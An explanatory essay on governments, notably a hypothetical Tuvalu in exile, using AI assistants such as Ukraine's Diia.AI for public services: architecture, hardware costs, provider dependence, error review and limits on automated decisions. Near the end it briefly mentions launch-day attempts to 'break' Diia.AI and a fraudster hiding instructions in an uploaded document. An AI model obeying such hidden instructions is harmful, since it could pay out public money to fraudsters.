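Tuvalu's population register would fit on a memory card, but a large AI model needs a server of specialised chips. Some governments now let citizens access their registers through such models. Most are large language models, which learn patterns from vast amounts of text and can answer questions in ordinary language. An assistant that replies at any hour would help a government with a dozen staff abroad and citizens in several time zones. But it also makes the government depend on another company, and people may find it harder to challenge a decision that a model helped to make.

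### Ukraine's Diia.AI

Ukraine launched Diia.AI on the Diia web portal in September 2025. The Ministry of Digital Transformation calls it the first national AI agent, meaning a program that carries out tasks as well as answering questions. The portal version explains more than 150 services and at first issued only one document, a certificate of income. A phone app version followed on 14 May 2026. It issues residence certificates for adults and children, and alerts drivers to new traffic fines with a link for paying them, according to the ministry's *Diia.AI on mobile* (2026). None of these tasks involves deciding who should receive a benefit.

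The assistant runs on Gemini, Google's family of AI models. Judging by the OECD's *Diia AI Assistant* (2025) and the ministry's *A global case study from Google* (2026), a request for an income certificate goes roughly like this:

1. A filter blocks requests that look harmful or suspicious.
2. A gateway strips out personal data.
3. Gemini, running in Google's cloud, matches what is left to a service.
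4. Diia's own system takes the figures from the state's registers and sends the certificate to the person's account and email.

In this design, the model itself should never supply the income figure, and register data stays out of Google's cloud. But people can type anything into a chat. If a woman mentions her neighbour's name and illness, the neighbour's privacy depends on the gateway detecting both.

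In the first two weeks, 20,000 people sent 64,000 messages. By March 2026, more than 200,000 people had used the portal's assistant, but it had issued just over 6,000 certificates, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine eyes AI agents that offer government services to citizens automatically*. That is about three certificates for every 100 users, so most people were probably asking questions. The app reaches far more people than the portal. EconoTimes' *Ukraine's Diia AI Agent Reached 3 Million Citizens in Its First Month* reports that the ministry counted 3 million users of the app's assistant in its first month, though it is unclear whether this includes people who only received an automatic notice of a fine.

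None of these figures measures mistakes. Users can mark a reply as effective or ineffective, and the OECD notes that answers may vary with the wording of a question. The summary of *Houston, We Have a Hallucination*, a talk by the ministry's technical chief for AI, Dmytro Ovcharenko, lists difficulties including unpredictable hallucinations, which are false answers that sound plausible, and the work of connecting the assistant to old registers. To reduce hallucinations, his team has the system look up relevant documents and give them to the model with each question. Without a published error rate, people outside the ministry can't tell how well this works.

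Ukraine's justice ministry has a separate assistant, Leksa, which gives information on 176 services, from registering a birth to registering property rights (Компьютерное Обозрение's *AI-асистентка Мін’юсту надає інформацію про 176 державних послуг*). People can use it to find out how to register a house sale, but a notary or registrar still has to register the sale.

### A national model built on Google's

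Ukraine is also developing its own language model, Siaivo ("radiance"), by training Google's Gemma further on Ukrainian text. Gemma is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its trained parameters and run it on their own hardware. The mobile operator Kyivstar is building Siaivo and paying for it. The partners first planned a release by December 2025 and then by late spring 2026, as Економічна правда reported in *"Сяйво" не зійшло за графіком* (2026). In August the digital minister, Oksana Ferchuk, promised a test version by the end of December and public access in January 2027, according to Економічна правда's *Мінцифри планує відкрити публічний доступ до національної LLM "Сяйво" у січні 2027*.

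Siaivo may not replace Gemini in Diia.AI. Danylo Tsvok, a ministry official, said earlier that Diia.AI would be the first service to use Siaivo (RBC-Ukraine's *AI with Ukrainian DNA*), and InternetUA still listed that plan in August. Ferchuk said the same week that she did not think the model would be connected with Diia, but she was answering a question about how the public would get access, so she may have meant only the January release.

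In *A year of AI-driven transformation*, the ministry calls its programme "sovereign AI" and lists Google, Meta, Nvidia, ElevenLabs and Deloitte as partners. The label has some basis despite these partnerships, because Google can't switch off a model once it is on Ukrainian servers. Kyivstar's team planned to train Siaivo on Google's machines and then move it to such servers, according to The Gaze's *Ukraine Develops Independent AI System Using Google Open Framework*.

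### Estonia and the small islands

Estonia's assistant, Bürokratt, does less than Diia.AI. It helps people find information about public services and passes them to a member of staff when it cannot answer, according to RIA's *Artificial Intelligence*. It replaced separate agency chatbots, which staff had to train by hand on fixed questions and answers, according to Apolitical. Estonia planned to add a large language model that looks up documents and then, from 2026, to build one adapted to Estonian (GovInsider's *Estonia eyes cross-border interoperability for Bürokratt, its ‘Siri of public services’*). RIA's description does not name the model Bürokratt uses now.

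In Estonia, RIA's Aruait project is working on the rules and technology that public bodies would need for AI assistants that act on their own. In June 2026, Prime Minister Kristen Michal backed digital identities for AI agents, which would let an agent act for a person or company within set limits and let auditors check what it did (Government of Estonia's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026)). Such an identity could prove which agent signed a form, but not that the form was correct.

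None of the main parts of Tuvalu's Digital Nation depends on an AI model. Staff can survey beaches, store recordings and eventually renew passports with ordinary software. Other small island states also have more basic work to do. In November 2026 the Island Digital Futures Institute, a research group in the Maldives, published a commentary titled "We connected the islands. Our online services are falling behind." Diia.AI could issue certificates because Ukraine had already spent years putting its registers and services online. An assistant in Tuvalu could explain how to renew a passport, but it could not start the renewal until there was an online service for it.

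### What would have to move abroad

To reopen a register abroad, a government needs its data, software, keys and staff. An AI service that uses the register needs all of these, and several other things:

- the model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training
- accelerators, the specialised chips that run large models quickly
- the written instructions that tell the model what it may do and when to hand over to a person
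- current documents for it to consult
- people who test it, review its work and take over difficult cases

The documents would go out of date fastest. A model has no information about events after its training unless someone supplies it. During an invasion, an assistant with last month's list of addresses might send people to a passport office that soldiers had occupied.

A large model may have a trillion parameters. If each takes up one byte, the weights fill 1,000 gigabytes. An accelerator such as Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory:

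1,000 ÷ 141 = 7.09, so the model needs at least eight.

Eight accelerators hold 1,128 gigabytes, which leaves 128 gigabytes after the model's weights are loaded. Much of that stores data about conversations in progress. If each conversation needed 2 gigabytes, the server could handle at most 64 at once. Engineers can fit the weights on four accelerators by storing each parameter in half a byte, usually with some loss of accuracy. At two bytes per parameter, the model would need 15 accelerators.

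Copying a model's weights abroad takes only a few hours on a fast connection, so the main constraint is the hardware to run it. A land register can run on almost any rented server, but a model may need a server with eight accelerators, which costs several hundred thousand dollars and requires substantial power and cooling. At $400,000, the server would cost about $33 per person in Tuvalu, or 31 cents per person in Estonia. In Tuvalu, it would also sit idle most of the time. If all 12,000 Tuvaluans asked two questions a month and each answer took ten seconds, the server would run for about 67 hours a month, even answering one question at a time.

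Many public services could use a much smaller model. By the end of September, Siaivo had reached 26 billion parameters, which take up 26 gigabytes at one byte each and fit on a single accelerator. INSAIT, a Bulgarian research institute, has released Ukrainian models with 4 and 12 billion parameters that also run on one chip. It reports that they beat open models up to five times their size on Ukrainian tests. INSAIT ran that comparison itself, but a model doesn't need to be very capable to match a request to one of 150 services.

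Qualified staff are scarce even in Ukraine, which has a large technology industry. *Ukraine's AI workforce grows 18%, but experienced engineers remain scarce, study shows* (Shakhova, 2026) reports on a study in which 79% of AI vacancies called for experience in deploying and maintaining models, but only 19% of specialists rated their own skills in this area highly. Tuvalu would find people with these skills even harder to recruit.

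### Three ways to run the model

A government can send each question to a provider's model over the internet, as Ukraine does with Gemini. It can license a provider's model and run it on machines that the state controls. Or it can download an open-weight model and run it on its own hardware. The three arrangements fail in different ways:

| | Provider's model over the internet | Provider's model on state machines | Open-weight model on state hardware |
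|---|---|---|---|
| The provider withdraws | The assistant stops | It runs until the licence expires, without updates | It keeps running |
| The provider retires the model | Requests fail | Depends on the contract | The state can keep the old version |
| The outside connection fails | The assistant stops, even if the registers work | It works for people who can still reach the state's site | It works for people who can still reach the state's site |
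| Main costs | A fee for each request | Hardware, licence and staff | Hardware and staff |

Retirement is the most predictable of these failures, and Ukraine has probably already experienced it. The OECD's entry, last updated in December 2025, lists Gemini 2.0 Flash as Diia.AI's model. Google Cloud's *Model versions* dates that model's release to 5 February 2025 and its retirement to 1 June 2026, less than nine months after Diia.AI's launch. Requests to a retired model typically return an error, so the ministry presumably switched to a newer version. The model was available for only 16 months, whereas Estonia would get 24 months' notice before losing its room in Luxembourg.

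Google also blocks new access to a model one month before retiring it. A government that had to rebuild its assistant in a new account abroad during that month could not use the model it had tested. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash migration path preserving Canadian data residency in northamerica-northeast1*, a post on Google's developer forum, a customer had to process data in Canada, but the recommended replacements seemed to be available only through American, European or global sites. A state with a strict data residency law might have to change the law or turn off its assistant.

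A new model may also behave differently. Suppose officials test a replacement on 500 old requests with known answers and find no mistakes. By a standard statistical rule, they can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 3 in 500, or 0.6%. If the service handles 40,000 requests a year, the model could still make up to 240 errors a year. These are most likely to occur in unusual cases, because a sample of 500 will contain few of them.

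Sudden failures are harder to plan for. ChatGPT had a large outage on 25 November 2026, which users in Ukraine also reported (УНН's *У ChatGPT стався масштабний збій* (2026)). Diia.AI runs on Gemini, not ChatGPT, but its voice feature on the portal also depends on a second company, ElevenLabs (*Дія.AI*). People can still find Diia's services through its menus, so if Gemini failed, they would lose some convenience but not access to their certificates. That would change if the ministry stopped maintaining the older menus, or offered some services only in the chat, a possibility Ovcharenko raises in *Our goal is to launch AI in the Diia app* (2025).

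Running a provider's model on the state's own computers solves the connection problem, but a small state may not be offered the model it wants. Roman Kyslyi, Ukraine's chief AI officer, told 24 Kanal in June 2026 that Ukrainian businesses could not host the huge models of OpenAI and Anthropic, the most powerful of which are closed. The licence also lets the provider, and the government it answers to, keep some control over the service.

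An open-weight model gives a state the most independence, but its answers are usually somewhat worse. Kyslyi told 24 Kanal that it was hard to match the quality of the largest closed models' answers, but that open models were already good enough for most tasks. He said that small open models such as Google's Gemma 4 answer fairly well without modification, and would answer in the right context if connected to the right sources. Diia.AI launched on a model that was already seven months old, so issuing certificates does not seem to require the newest model.

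But "most tasks" may not include explaining Ukrainian property law or holding a conversation in Tuvaluan, so a government would have to test a model on its own services first. A state that keeps the same model for three years will fall behind those that update theirs. A sensible compromise would be to use a provider's model day to day and keep a small open-weight model tested and ready, with ordinary forms in case both fail. Tuvalu could probably afford that, since a small model needs only one accelerator.

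### One refused claim

Suppose Tuvalu's government has moved to Brisbane and uses its fishing revenue to pay an allowance for each citizen's child. A Tuvaluan mother in Auckland applies by phone for her baby. An AI system reads the New Zealand birth certificate she uploads and searches the population register, which still lists her under her maiden name. It finds no match, treats neither parent as a citizen and drafts a refusal.

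An official in Brisbane has to approve the draft. If she has 200 to check in a seven-hour day, she has about two minutes for each. Nearly all the drafts she saw this month were right, and people who check a usually reliable machine tend to stop looking for mistakes. She approves it, and the mother gets a letter saying her child is not Tuvaluan.

The mother asks why her application was refused. To answer properly, the government needs to have kept the application, the register search, the rule in force that day, the exact version of the model and its instructions, the draft, and the name of the official who approved it. Asking the model for its reasons afterwards is not enough, because its explanation will be plausible but may not be what led to the refusal.

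With an open-weight model, staff could load the same version and rerun the claim with the mother's maiden name instead of her married name. If the refusal turned into an approval, they would have found the fault. They could not run this test on a hosted model that the provider had since retired.

On review, a second official who has not seen the draft should assess the claim from the beginning. He might phone the mother, learn her maiden name, correct the register and pay her. The review could take ten minutes if the government has somebody to do it.

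If the review fails too, she can appeal to a Tuvaluan court, which could hear the case by video. But she would need a lawyer who knew Tuvaluan law, and the fee might be more than the allowance is worth. A New Zealand court would probably refuse to review another state's decision about its own benefits. She also could not vote against the ministers responsible unless Tuvalu had by then let citizens abroad vote.

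Every woman who married after leaving Tuvalu could have the same problem. A clerk might notice the pattern after a few complaints, but the AI system would keep making the mistake until somebody changed it. If the women still lived on Funafuti, they would soon compare letters, and a local journalist might ask the minister about them, but with the women spread across Auckland, Brisbane and Suva, each might assume that her case was a one-off.

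Even a country with strong institutions can be slow to correct such errors. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in the mid-2010s, used a simple automated calculation, not AI, to accuse welfare recipients of owing money. It raised unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. Journalists, legal aid lawyers and members of parliament challenged the scheme, but the government took until November 2019 to concede in court that one of these debts was unlawful. A government in exile might not have journalists, lawyers or legislators putting this kind of pressure on it.

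### Advice or decisions

Suppose 10,000 citizens abroad each make four requests a year. At 15 minutes a request, the work takes 10,000 hours, which would occupy about six full-time clerks. If an AI system prepared each case and a clerk needed only three minutes to check it, the work would take 2,000 hours, or slightly more than one clerk works in a year. A small government in exile would therefore get most of the savings from AI while its clerks still made every decision.

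There are good reasons to stop there. An exiled government already has to persuade banks and border guards that its acts are valid. They can question a named official who signs a certificate, but a bank might be warier of a certificate approved by an American company's model. Attackers would also have more to gain. Ukrainians tried to "break" Diia.AI on the day it was released, according to Ovcharenko's interview. Tricking an assistant that only gives information would mostly embarrass the ministry, but if an assistant could pay money, a fraudster might hide instructions to it in an uploaded document.

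Supporters of automatic decisions can reply that human checks are often weaker than they look. The official in Brisbane approved a wrong refusal after two minutes, so her signature gave the mother little protection. Delay also harms people, since a family that has fled an invasion may need its allowance the same night, when the only clerk is asleep in another time zone. And in a community of 12,000 people, the clerk may have to decide a cousin's application. An automatic system might be fairer, as long as somebody tested that it treated everyone alike.

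Many routine decisions do not need an AI model. An ordinary program can check that a child is under 18 and has a parent who is a citizen, give the same answer every time, and record which condition failed. Diia.AI already divides the work similarly, with Gemini interpreting the request and the registers supplying the certificate. A model is most useful when the evidence is messy, as with a foreign birth certificate or a name spelled three ways. In those cases, a person should review the evidence before the state refuses a request.

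A government could therefore let the system approve claims but not refuse them. If a claim meets every condition, the system pays it at once. Otherwise the claim goes to an official, who must contact the applicant before refusing it. This would have caught the mistake in Auckland. The system could still pay people who do not qualify, so the government should use it only for modest payments and for certificates it can cancel. A wrong entry in the citizenship register is much more serious, since it may lead to a passport, a vote and a claim to citizenship for the person's children.

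Estonia's plans for Bürokratt include a similar limit. People are still to be able to choose in significant matters, "so that not everything is fully automated", according to Interoperable Europe. Ukraine has not yet written its rules. Glavcom reported in June that a working group is due to draft an AI law by the end of 2026. The law could settle who is responsible for a wrong refusal before Diia.AI can issue one.
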